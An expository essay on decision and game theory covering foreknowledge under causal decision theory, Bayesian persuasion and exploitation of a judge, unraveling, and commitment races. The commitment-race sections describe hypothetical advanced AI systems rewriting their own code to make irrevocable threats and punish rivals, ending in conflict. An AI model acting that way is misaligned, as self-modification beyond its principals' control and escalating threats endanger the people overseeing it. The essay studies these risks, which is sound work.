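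In the five-and-ten problem, the agent learns about its choice by reasoning. Philosophers have also asked what someone should do if she receives news of the result from the future. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow defines *foreknowledge* as knowledge caused by the future event it is about. A time-travelling oracle, for example, might have it. David Lewis, who defended CDT, thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", but Gallow argues that they raise no new problem for CDT.

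Suppose you can bet on a fair coin, winning $100 if it lands heads and losing $50 if it lands tails, and a reliable oracle tells you it will land tails. If CDT required you to use the chances, the bet would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, and you should take it. The philosopher Jack Spencer regards this as a threat to CDT, and denies that you could know the result while the chance of heads was still one half. Gallow thinks you could, and that the mistake is to use the chances. Your bet does not affect how the coin lands, so you should hold the result fixed when deciding whether to bet. Since the coin will land tails, the bet would lose you $50, so under CDT you should decline it.

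In another case, Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister, and coal for the other. You have a sticker to put on one of the gifts, and an oracle says that the gift you choose will contain the toy. Under a decision theory that Christopher Hitchcock proposed, you should put the sticker on your own gift. Gallow replies that the sticker cannot change what Santa has already done. If you paid $90 to put the sticker on your gift, a friend who could see inside both gifts would think you were wasting your money, whichever one had the toy. Under EDT you should pay if you want the toy enough, as in the termite case.

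Foreknowledge is more troubling when your choice does affect the event. A pauper about to go into battle has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour, and a 10 per cent chance if he does not. Gallow values the outcomes at 11 if the pauper survives and keeps his savings, 10 if he survives with armour, 1 if he dies with his savings unspent, and 0 if he buys armour and dies. Without an oracle, the expected value of buying armour is 9 and that of going without is 2, so he should buy it.

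Now an oracle tells him that he will survive. Let b be his probability that he will buy the armour.

- If he is going to buy it, he will survive and get 10. If he is not, then buying it would give him a 90 per cent chance of surviving, which is worth 9. Buying is therefore worth 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b.
- If he is not going to buy it, he will survive and get 11. If he is, then going without would be worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Going without is therefore worth 11(1 − b) + 2b = 11 − 9b.

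Buying is better than going without if b is above 1/5, and worse if b is below 1/5. Under CDT, then, he should do whichever he is confident he will do. As with the two correct forecasts for the bank, expecting to make either choice supports making it.

Gallow agrees that advice should not depend in this way on what someone expects to do, but he argues that CDT has this problem even without foreknowledge. If a fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever city she predicted you would visit, CDT recommends going wherever you expect to go. If Death is waiting in the predicted city instead, CDT recommends going to the city you don't expect to visit.

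This defence depends on the version of CDT. Gallow's version adds requirements about what stays the same when an agent imagines choosing differently, and he accepts that Lewis's version may face new problems. Gallow also considers only what the pauper should do after hearing the news, not whether the pauper should want to hear it. If the pauper would go without armour after hearing that he will survive, an accurate oracle can give him that news only if he will be one of the 10 per cent who survive without it.

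Reuben Stern disagrees with Gallow about whether an agent should take foreknowledge for granted when choosing. Suppose smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well smoke, since you know the damage is coming. Gallow replies that, if nothing but smoking blackens lungs, you don't know that your lungs will blacken whatever you do. If you decided not to smoke, you would have reason to think the oracle was wrong or that you had misremembered what she said.

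Gallow makes the same point with a choice between $1 and $100. If an oracle tells you that you will take the $1, you should still take the $100. You may know that you will take the $1, but only because you will choose badly, and you would not have known it if you had chosen well. The program in the five-and-ten problem cannot correct itself this way, because once it has proved P, it takes the $5 without considering whether P would still be true if it took the $10.

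## True information supplied by someone who wants to steer you

A forecaster can choose between true forecasts only if her announcement affects the event. A more common way to steer people with the truth is to choose which evidence to generate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can often do this even to a receiver who reasons perfectly and knows what the sender is doing.

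The philosopher David Thorstad adapts their main example in *Exploitative informing*. Every week a company called BigFarm asks a judge to award it a small farmer's land. Everyone knows from past cases that the company is entitled to the land 30 per cent of the time. The judge will find for the company only if she is at least 50 per cent confident in its claim, so she is about to dismiss the case. The company then offers to run a test and report the result, whatever it is. The test always comes out positive if the company is entitled to the land, and 3/7 of the time if it is not.

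1. In 100 cases, the company is entitled to the land in 30, and all 30 tests are positive.
2. In the other 70 cases, 70 × 3/7 = 30 tests are positive and 40 are negative.
3. After a positive result, the judge's probability that the company is entitled to the land is therefore 30/60 = 0.5, and she finds for the company.
4. After a negative result, the probability is 0, and she finds for the farmer.

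The company wins 60 per cent of its cases although it deserves to win only 30 per cent, and the judge knows this. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, a prosecutor gets a judge to convict 60 per cent of defendants although the judge knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

Suppose the judge gets a utility of 1 for a correct ruling and 0 for a wrong one, and the company gets 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

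| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's expected utility | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Company's expected utility | 0 | 0.6 |
| Wrong rulings against the company, per 100 cases | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong rulings against farmers, per 100 cases | 0 | 30 |

The company's gain comes from the farmers, who lose 60 farms in every 100 cases, including 30 that were rightfully theirs. The judge makes as many mistakes as before, but all of them now favour the company.

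None of this violates Good's theorem, because the judge is no worse off for seeing the test. After a positive result she is indifferent between the two rulings, so finding for the farmer is still one of her best options whatever the result, and the test has no value to her. The theorem is about the utility of the person who learns, not the farmers' utility.

### Why the company cannot win more often

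However the company designs its test, the judge's confidence afterwards must, on average, equal her confidence beforehand. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The company wins only when she is at least 50 per cent confident, so if it wins with probability w, 0.5w cannot exceed 0.3, and w cannot exceed 0.6.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so some test can produce any pattern of later beliefs that averages 0.3. They also show that when the receiver has a finite list of acts to choose from, the sender can almost always expect to gain if she would not already do what he wants and there is some news he would like her to have. Bad news doesn't hurt the company, since the judge was going to rule against it anyway. The company therefore makes the bad news conclusive and the good news just strong enough to change the ruling.

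The example assumes that the judge finds for the company when she is exactly indifferent. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) warns that predictions can be very sensitive to such assumptions, but this one makes little difference in the court case. If the judge had to be 51 per cent confident, the company could use a slightly stricter test and still win about 59 per cent of the time.

### Is the judge exploited?

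The company tells no lies and hides no results. The judge starts with the same information as the company and knows its goal and how it plans to achieve it. Thorstad still thinks the company exploits her, and describes five marks of exploitation to support this.

The company can gather evidence and the judge cannot, so the company can choose among all the patterns of her beliefs that average 0.3. It uses this power to manipulate her, picking whichever pattern makes her rule its way most often.

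The company also keeps the whole benefit of the test. Thorstad compares the judge to someone who is offered a nickel while another player keeps the rest of $10. People often reject very unequal offers, even though they then get nothing. The company may also reduce the total benefit to increase its own share. Suppose it has insurance that gives it a utility of 0.5 when it loses. A perfect test would give the judge 1 and the company 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, for a total of 1.65. The company prefers the original test, which gives it 0.8 and leaves the judge at 0.7, for a total of 1.5.

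Another mark is that the test changes the kind of mistake the judge makes, in the company's favour, without making mistakes less common. The last mark is that supplying information this way does more damage when the parties are unequal and have a lasting relationship. Thorstad's example is the company's lawyer. A case has an 80 per cent chance of needing 50 hours of his work and a 20 per cent chance of needing 100, and nobody knows which at the start. Each hour of work lowers his utility by 1, and the company pays him only if he does enough work. If the fee is worth 60, he should refuse the case, because his expected utility is 0.8 × 60 − 50 = −2 if he works 50 hours and 60 − 100 = −40 if he works 100.

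Now the company promises to tell him truthfully, after 50 hours, whether he has done enough. If he hasn't, he will carry on, since another 50 hours will earn him 60. Taking the case is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0 to him, which is just enough to make him accept. The company gets its case prosecuted fully every time, and he gains nothing on average. Without the promise, the company would have had to offer at least 62.5 to get him to start.

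According to Thorstad, almost all theorists of exploitation hold that a person can be exploited by a deal she agrees to and does not lose by. A hiker dying of thirst may agree to a lifetime of servitude in return for water, and be better off than if she had died, but the passer-by who offers the deal still exploits her. Thorstad also applies the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's account, in which exploiters use a person's vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to extract a benefit. The judge is vulnerable in this sense because she needs evidence that only the company can provide.

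This description fits the lawyer better than the judge. He could have held out for a higher fee if the company had no way to inform him, but the company takes nothing from the judge that she would otherwise have had. The farmers have the stronger complaint, although the company never tried to change their beliefs.

### Whether she may refuse the evidence

Even if the company is exploiting the judge, she may have no good reason to refuse the test. Good's theorem implies that seeing it cannot lower her expected utility. Thorstad adds that, by Patrick Maher's 1990 theorem, seeing it cannot lower the expected accuracy of her beliefs either, if she measures accuracy with a suitable scoring rule. Here her expected accuracy rises, since her expected penalty under the squared penalty falls from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

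Thorstad looks for an epistemic reason to refuse in other qualities she might want her beliefs to have. She was already well calibrated, because the claims she was 30 per cent confident in were true 30 per cent of the time. The test also does not reduce the number of wrong rulings she makes. She has little to gain, but that doesn't give her a reason to refuse. The epistemic case therefore rests mainly on Thorstad's suggestion that the company wrongs her as a knower by managing her evidence and beliefs for its own ends.

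She could justify refusing on practical grounds by appealing to known exceptions to Good's theorem, such as doubt about whether she will update correctly. She could also assign negative utility to being manipulated. Refusing would then be consistent with the theorem, which covers only information that can be gathered without any loss of utility, but critics object that adding negative utilities like this lets a theory justify almost anything. People who do not think that expected utility settles what is permissible can say more directly that she may refuse because the company is treating her as a tool. Thorstad presents all of these as possible justifications and does not claim to settle the matter.

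The judge cannot protect herself by caring more about the farmers. Suppose she thinks that wrongly taking a farmer's land is three times as bad as wrongly leaving it with him. She will then find for the company only if she is at least 75 per cent confident. The company will respond with a stricter test and win 40 per cent of its cases, and farmers will wrongly lose 10 farms in 100 cases instead of 30. But the test is still worth nothing by her own standards, because without it she makes 30 mistakes in 100 cases, each counting as 1, and with it she makes 10, each counting as 3.

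Thorstad also suggests that people in her position should gather their own evidence, or that others should gather it for them. This would weaken the company's power, which depends on being the only source.

### What awareness lacks

The judge can gain from the company's test only if she demands more confidence than she thinks the decision needs. Suppose she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, as before, but can publicly commit to finding for the company only if her confidence reaches some level t, where t is at least one half. The following calculation extends Thorstad's example to this case.

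1. The company's best response is a test that is always positive when it is entitled to the land, and positive just often enough otherwise to leave her confidence at t.
2. Her later beliefs must average 0.3, so the test is positive with probability 0.3/t.
3. After a positive result, she finds for the company and is right with probability t. This contributes (0.3/t) × t = 0.3 to her expected utility.
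4. After a negative result, she finds for the farmer and is always right, which contributes 1 − 0.3/t.
5. Her expected utility is therefore 1.3 − 0.3/t.

| Confidence she requires | Her expected utility | Cases the company wins | Farms wrongly lost, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 60% | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 50% | 20 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 40% | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 0 |

Knowing the company's plan did not help the judge, but a rule would if it were binding. Suppose she only announces that she will require a confidence of 0.6 to rule in the company's favour, and the company runs a test that leaves her at 0.55. She will break her word, because doing so raises her chance of ruling correctly from 45 to 55 per cent. The company can foresee this, so it has no reason to improve its test. The duopoly owner who could not credibly ignore her rival's output had the same problem.

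*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) studies a receiver who can commit to a response before the sender chooses what to investigate. If she knows what the sender wants and which tests are available, she can threaten to do what the sender likes least unless the sender runs the best one. The threat fails if she is wrong about which tests are available. Suppose the company's most accurate test is positive in 5 per cent of the cases where the company has no claim. A positive result then makes the judge at most about 90 per cent confident that the claim is good. If she has insisted on certainty, she will never find for the company and will get 0.7, when following the test would have given her 0.965.

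Bergemann and colleagues propose a *quota*, which fixes in advance how often the receiver will take each decision. For example, a chief executive may announce that he will dismiss 10 per cent of every division, regardless of the evaluations. A manager who wants a large team can no longer protect its size by designing lenient evaluations, so he may as well design ones that identify the right people to dismiss. They prove that a quota is the best rule for a receiver who knows neither the sender's bias nor the available tests and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. In their main model, the sender shares the receiver's goals but also prefers some decisions to others. BigFarm, however, does not care about justice, so a quota of 30 farms in 100 would remove its reason to mislead the judge without giving it a reason to inform her.

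A receiver who makes no commitment and always does what seems best can, in the worst case, lose the entire value of full information. The judge loses all of it, since a perfect test would have raised her expected utility from 0.7 to 1. Making a commitment would solve this only if the company could not commit to its test first.

### When silence gives the sender away

We have assumed so far that the company reports every result, which Kamenica and Gentzkow think is realistic in some settings. Prosecutors in the United States, for example, must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. When a sender can withhold facts, people can sometimes protect themselves just by being suspicious. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzed a salesman whose customers assume that any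 information he withholds is unfavourable to his product.

Suppose each seller has a certificate that grades his product from 1 to 5, all grades are equally common, and buyers pay the average grade they expect.

1. If no seller showed his certificate, buyers would pay 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show theirs.
2. The silent sellers would then have grades of 1, 2 or 3, and buyers would pay them 2. A seller with a 3 would show his certificate.
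3. The remaining silent sellers would have a 1 or a 2, and buyers would pay them 1.5. A seller with a 2 would show his certificate.
4. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain by speaking up, and buyers would know what their silence meant.

Economists call this *unraveling*. The buyers refuse to pay a silent seller more than 1 because they correctly believe his product is worth 1, so they don't need to commit to refusing in advance. The judge's threat was not credible because carrying it out would have meant acting against her beliefs.

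Unraveling requires that sellers can show their certificates for free and cannot forge them. Buyers must also know that the seller has a certificate, understand that he wants a high price, and draw the right conclusion from his silence. Suppose half the sellers have no certificate, and their products are worth 3 on average. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 then stay silent, and buyers pay silent sellers (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7, or about 2.57. Buyers still get what they pay for on average, but sellers without certificates get less than their products are worth on average, because buyers cannot distinguish them from sellers hiding a 1 or a 2.

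Unraveling does not help the judge, because the company has no better evidence to hide. The company chose a test that would leave it as uncertain as she is. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the sender conceal verifiable results makes no difference if the receiver knows which test he ran, since she can then be suspicious when he reports nothing.

The judge may not know about every test, however. Suppose the company can secretly repeat its test after a negative result and report only a positive one. When it has no claim, it gets a positive result 3/7 + 4/7 × 3/7 = 33/49 of the time, or about 67 per cent. If the judge knew the company could do this, a positive report would leave her only 39 per cent confident. Even a slight suspicion of a second try would lower her confidence below 50 per cent, and she would find for the farmer. The company would have to offer a stricter test to win.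 The judge needs no commitment in this case, because her suspicion changes what she believes.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who commits to a public test and can then run more in private. The sender does worse in every equilibrium than a fully committed sender would if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run, and if the sender could benefit from selective reporting after the public test that would otherwise have been ideal.

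In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender gathers all his evidence in private. The receiver knows he may be withholding something, but in some equilibrium the sender can still do as well as a committed sender. This requires that the sender can always run at least one test, and that the receiver has a punishing response that the sender never prefers to the acts he wants, such as finding for the farmer. So whether suspicion protects the judge depends on how the company gathers its evidence and which equilibrium they reach.

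### People who react too much

So far, the judge has updated perfectly. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) ask how much an exploiter could take from someone who does not. In their model, the victim privately sees some evidence. The exploiter does not see it, but he knows how she tends to misjudge evidence, and he offers her bets that she can decline.

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and the evidence should leave a person either 70 or 30 per cent confident in it. She overreacts to favourable evidence and becomes 90 per cent confident. An exploiter then offers her a bet that wins 1 if the claim is true and loses 4 if it is false. The bet seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so she accepts, but it is really worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. She declines the bet after unfavourable evidence, which arrives half the time, so her average loss is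 0.25. The exploiter can make that loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes.

Now suppose she underreacts and ends up only 60 or 40 per cent confident. The exploiter could offer her a bet against the claim that wins her 65 if the claim is false and loses her 35 if it is true. After favourable evidence, she wrongly accepts the bet, which is really worth −5. But she also accepts it after unfavourable evidence, when it is worth 35, so on average she gains 15.

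Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that nobody can make a person who always underreacts lose on average in this way. Her belief lies between her starting belief and the correct one, so any bet she wrongly accepts was already attractive before she saw the evidence. Her gains after other results outweigh the loss. Their theorem about overreaction depends on a condition that always holds when the evidence has two possible results. With more results, someone may overreact to one of them and still hold a belief within the range that correct reasoning could produce. The proof does not apply in that case. They also show that an exploiter can profit from someone who occasionally mistakes evidence against her view for evidence in its favour.

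People mostly underreact to evidence in experiments that tell them the starting odds and the quality of the evidence, but in surveys, professional forecasters, households and investors overreact to news. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that underreaction is common because it is safer, although their theorem cannot show that this is why.

Their exploiter offers bets instead of evidence, but the formula for the judge's expected utility gives a similar result. Let t now stand for the confidence that the evidence justifies when she finds for the company. Suppose she overreacts to good news for the company, moving twice as far from 30 per cent as she should. She then feels 50 per cent confident when the evidence justifies only 40. The company can win 75 per cent of its cases, and her expected utility falls to 1.3 − 0.3/0.4 = 0.55, so she would be better off without the test.

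If she changes her belief only two thirds as much as the evidence warrants, she will not feel 50 per cent confident until the evidence justifies 60 per cent. Her expected utility is then 0.8, the same as if she had bound herself to require 60 per cent confidence. As long as the company knows how she reacts, her underreaction has the same effect as the binding rule, and she never has to rule against what she believes. But underreacting would leave her worse off if the evidence came from someone with no interest in the case, because she would sometimes disregard a result that should have convinced her.

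## Manipulators who anticipate your defence, and the race to commit first

A binding rule could protect BigFarm's judge only if the company had not already committed to its test. This kind of defence works only if the opponent responds to it, and an opponent who anticipates it can commit in advance not to respond.

A game of Chicken with numerical payoffs shows the difficulty. If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10.

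### No policy is safe

Suppose she expects him to be clever, and he expects the same of her.

1. She plans to watch him and make her best response. He works this out and goes straight, and she swerves because −1 is better than −10. By choosing his own move, he has chosen hers.
2. To prevent this, she adopts a rule of going straight whatever he does. If he learns of the rule in time, his best response is to swerve, and she gets 1.
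3. He foresees that a driver in her position would adopt such a rule to make him swerve. He therefore binds himself to go straight whatever rule she adopts. If she learns of this before she has bound herself, her best response is to give up the rule and swerve.
4. She foresees that too, and binds herself to ignore any commitment he makes to discourage hers.

The drivers could go on reasoning like this forever. Thinking one step further helps a driver only if the other finds out in time and gives way. If she stops reasoning at step 2 and he stops at step 3, and neither knows which step the other reached, they crash.

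A cleverer policy does not get her out of this. Whatever her policy is, it must tell her what to do against a driver who has bound himself to go straight no matter what. If it tells her to swerve, anyone who knows her policy can bind himself in this way, and she gets −1. If it tells her to go straight, she crashes whenever she meets someone who bound himself without knowing her policy. Her payoffs from four simple policies show the same pattern:

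| Her policy | He has already bound himself to go straight | He knows her policy and makes his best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 |
| Do the opposite of what he does | −1 | −1 |
| Copy what he does | −10 | 0 |
| Always go straight | −10 | 1 |

She would like to swerve only for drivers who would have gone straight anyway, and keep going straight against those who are counting on her to swerve. But she may be unable to tell them apart, and if she makes this exception, the second kind of driver has a reason to pretend to be the first.

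### The argument for commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this trap pushes agents to commit before they know enough. His argument is about *consequentialists*, meaning agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts. Such an agent does not care how its options came about, even if someone made them worse on purpose. The argument has five steps.

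1. A consequentialist gives way to a commitment it has learned of if resisting would cost more. Kokotajlo calls such agents "cowards".
2. It also makes demands of its own when it expects others to give way and not to retaliate. He therefore calls them "bullies" as well.
3. Among such agents, one that commits early can control much of what the others do later. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have bound themselves to.
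4. An agent that commits early knows less about the world, about the others and about which commitments are wise.
5. Two agents may then make incompatible commitments in ignorance of each other, and neither can back down.

The first three steps are familiar from the owner who chose his output first and the driver who threw away his steering wheel. The fourth is more troubling because it turns pressure to commit into pressure to stop learning. Kokotajlo claims that the stakes are high enough to deserve much more thought, but not that disaster is likely.

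In his main example, two advanced AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Years later they meet and end up at war.

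These two ideas of fairness can lead to very different divisions. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 acres, each gets nothing if they disagree, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 acres. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its best possible result, so the first gets about 67 acres and the second about 33. If the first party asks for 67 acres, both may be sincere when the first thinks it is being fair and the second thinks it is being bullied.

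"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others, not to clock time. An agent gives way only to commitments it has learned of. Suppose a driver is going to throw out his steering wheel on Friday, and his rival works this out on Monday and resolves to swerve. He has won the race to commit first, even though his commitment comes after her decision. If he had thrown out the wheel a year ago and she had never found out, it would have had no effect on her.

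An agent can therefore lose the race just by thinking about her opponent. If she tries to predict what he is likely to do, she may realize that he will go straight whatever she does, and her best response is then to swerve. The buyer who feared an Adversarial Offer could delete an email unread, but a conclusion that an agent might reach by accident is harder to avoid. Kokotajlo adds that agents have a strong incentive to adopt updatelessness early, which means following whatever policy looked best from their earlier probabilities. He compares this to making many commitments at once.

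### How two careful drivers crash

Let p be a driver's probability that the other driver will learn of her commitment in time and swerve. Committing to go straight is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10. Suppose that if she waits, he will commit instead and she will have to swerve, for a payoff of −1. Committing is better if 11p − 10 is greater than −1, so p must be above 9/11, or about 0.82.

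Suppose both drivers put p at 0.9. Each values committing at −0.1 and waiting at −1, so both commit and get −10. Each thinks a crash has a probability of only 0.1, but it is certain because they reason the same way.

The result depends on what each driver expects to happen if she doesn't commit. If they choose at the same moment and he might swerve anyway, swerving is worth p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = p − 1. Going straight is then better only if p is above 0.9, and a driver who puts it at exactly 0.9 is indifferent. This version has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and they crash one time in a hundred. Drivers who fear being second therefore commit with less confidence than they would otherwise need.

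Each driver could have avoided the crash by finding out what the other had done. If she could check in secret whether he had already committed, she could swerve if he had and commit if he had not. By her own probabilities, this would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared with −0.1 if she commits blindly. But if he knew she was going to check, he would commit before she did so, and she would swerve and get −1. She therefore has a good reason not to look, and so does he. In Poulsen and Roos's experiment, public ignorance led the players towards an even split, but these drivers also commit themselves, and nothing in their situation leads them to compromise.

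DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a similar example. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may commit before either sees that the other has.

Each system could commit to demanding 60 per cent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni points out that each might expect the other to notice this exception and exploit it by making a high demand. Each then has a reason to leave the exception out, so they could again end up with incompatible commitments.

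### Reputation, blindfolds and fair offers

Among people, reputation often prevents such fights. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over his lunch money if he expects that to lead to much more bullying. Kokotajlo agrees that reputation usually matters more than the immediate gain when the stakes are low, but he doubts that it would restrain advanced AI systems as effectively. They could bind themselves by changing their own code, and they would find it easier to make their commitments believable. Some would be hard to retaliate against, and they might not expect to meet many other powerful agents who would punish weakness. He also notes that people sometimes make brutal threats and fight ruinous fights, especially when no authority governs them.

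Reputation can even make matters worse. A driver who will play again may refuse to swerve even though she knows the other committed first, because she hopes future opponents will fear her.

Another objection is that a driver can protect herself by wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo replies that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment, because it binds the driver to act on what she already believes. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash if each believes the other will probably swerve.

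Agents that can truly bind themselves may be very reluctant to do so, and Kokotajlo accepts that they will weigh the risk of a foolish commitment against the risk of being too late. But the best time for one agent to commit is still earlier than would be best for everyone, because part of the benefit of being early comes at the others' expense.

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. His example is the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6 for himself. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, which is worse than proposing the fair split, however early he committed to his demand.

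The same method works in Chicken. If the other driver has bound himself to go straight, she could swerve with a probability slightly below 10/11. He would then expect slightly less than 10/11 × 1 + 1/11 × (−10) = 0, his payoff if both swerved. This removes his reason to bind himself, without making a crash certain. But if he has bound himself anyway, they crash about one time in eleven, and she expects about −1.82 instead of the −1 she would get by swerving for certain.

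This approach also limits the damage when people disagree about what is fair. Suppose each player thinks $6 is their own fair share, and the proposer demands it. The responder thinks the proposer deserves only $4, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 4/6. About a third of their bargains fail, which is a substantial loss, but the rest still succeed.

Kokotajlo largely agrees, and thinks that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle such cases well. But he points out that Yudkowsky's agent is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense. Once someone has demanded $6, refusing means losing the remaining $4, so an agent that considered only the consequences of its present choice would accept. He worries that people might build AI systems on standard theories of rational choice that recommend choosing this way, or that a system might get caught in a race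 to commit before it has learned to reason better.

Wei Dai devised an early version of updateless decision theory and has thought about the problem on and off since 2009. He is less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one game, but Dai does not know how to turn that into a general theory of choice. He thinks the answer might be that everyone tries to win the race to commit first as cleverly as possible, or mixes racing with trade.

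Another critic argues that an opponent can use Yudkowsky's reasoning too. Suppose the proposer thinks $6 is his fair share, and commits to punishing responders more harshly the further their idea of fairness is from his. If the responder expects him to keep to this, she has a reason to change her idea of fairness, just as Yudkowsky's policy changes the proposer's incentives. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently capable agents would not reward an opponent for trying to think one level higher, and would refuse the bad offer. The critic replies that the responder loses money too, and asks why most capable agents should share Yudkowsky's view of how to play. That seems the right question, since an agent that starts out believing most others will give way has reason to be stubborn.

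### Could superintelligent agents solve it easily?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) claims that the supposed time pressure does not exist. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. According to the post, such a system can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates its opponents to find out what they have committed to, and before its own thinking becomes too complex for others to simulate.

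The post also proposes a way to limit the losses when claims collide. Two parties each decide how much of a pie to claim before seeing the other's claim. If both claim 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, then a further half a percentage point of the other's pie for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If each ends up with x per cent, then x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x), so x = 47, only 3 points less than an even split.

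The second punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, a party might as well claim 70 per cent. If the other claimed only 30, the greedy party would keep 70, and otherwise it would keep as much as if it had claimed modestly.

The rule works less well the more the claims overlap. If both parties claim d per cent and punish each other in the same way, each gets 200 − 3d per cent. Two claims of 60 per cent, as in DiGiovanni's example, would leave each side with 20 per cent, and two claims of two thirds would destroy the whole pie. The proposal therefore depends on each side guessing the other's claim quite closely without looking at it.

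The post's author soon lost confidence in the main argument. In an update on 13 April 2025, they put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent. They worried that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced before committing. Three days later, they acknowledged a "potentially fatal flaw".

The flaw concerns an opponent that has turned itself into a "rock with an ultimatum", which cannot change its demand. Suppose an agent's policy makes an exception for rocks that became rocks before they could have known about the exception, and gives in only to them. This seems to improve the agent's results against them without encouraging anyone else to become a rock. But if agents reason this way, becoming a rock is again a winning move for anyone who does it without knowing about the exception, and the race to commit first resumes. The author still thinks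 that the rule for sharing the pie could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

A commenter on the post suggests a possible way out, which is to treat refusing a rock's demand as punishment for the earlier decision to become a rock. If agents generally refuse such demands, and those considering becoming rocks can predict this, fewer will do so. But the agents who became rocks may have been too simple or too hasty to predict the refusal, in which case it could not have deterred them.

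### Time to take a commitment back

The *Boomerang protocol* would give agents time to discover a collision before their commitments became final. It requires a shared commitment system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each agent published each commitment. It has three main rules.

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, and the agent that made it can still withdraw it.
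2. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent has no reason to reveal it.
3. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other commitment becomes final first.

Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into a game of Chicken, and Bob, who has not seen this, throws out his a second later. Each commitment is tentative for one minute. Bob can now submit the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine", but Alice can't do the same, because her commitment becomes final first. She keeps it and Bob swerves, so Alice gets 1 and Bob gets −1, instead of −10 each. A fourth rule lets them bargain for something better, such as both stopping while Bob pays Alice a small sum.

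Bob could still keep his commitment, hoping that Alice will back down. But both of them know who was first, and only Bob can give in safely, so the obvious way for them to coordinate is for Bob to give in. The second rule also has a loophole. Alice could announce her decision publicly and pay a reliable third party to seal and submit it for her, which would make the announcement believable.

The protocol's inventor thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to use it, since agents could make irrevocable commitments outside it. The protocol ranks commitments by when agents publish them. That would help when the danger comes from slow communication, as it does for Alice and Bob, but not when one agent can predict what another will do before either has published anything.

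Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could keep learning about most things but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents are likely to commit to until it has found a bargaining policy with good properties. It would then have a better chance of committing wisely without first giving in to a threat it had imagined. The difficulty, which also arose in the 2025 post, is that an agent may be unable to think about bargaining without learning something about its opponents.

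### Revealing facts only to those who won't exploit them

Some conflicts happen because one side has information that would make peace possible but that it cannot safely share. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack.

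For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war costs each side 0.1. The second country would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it will accept no less than 0.6 if strong and 0.2 if weak. The first country thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the second is weak. If the first country offers 0.2, it expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.68. If it offers 0.6, it is sure of peace but keeps only 0.4. It therefore makes the low offer, and a strong opponent goes to war.

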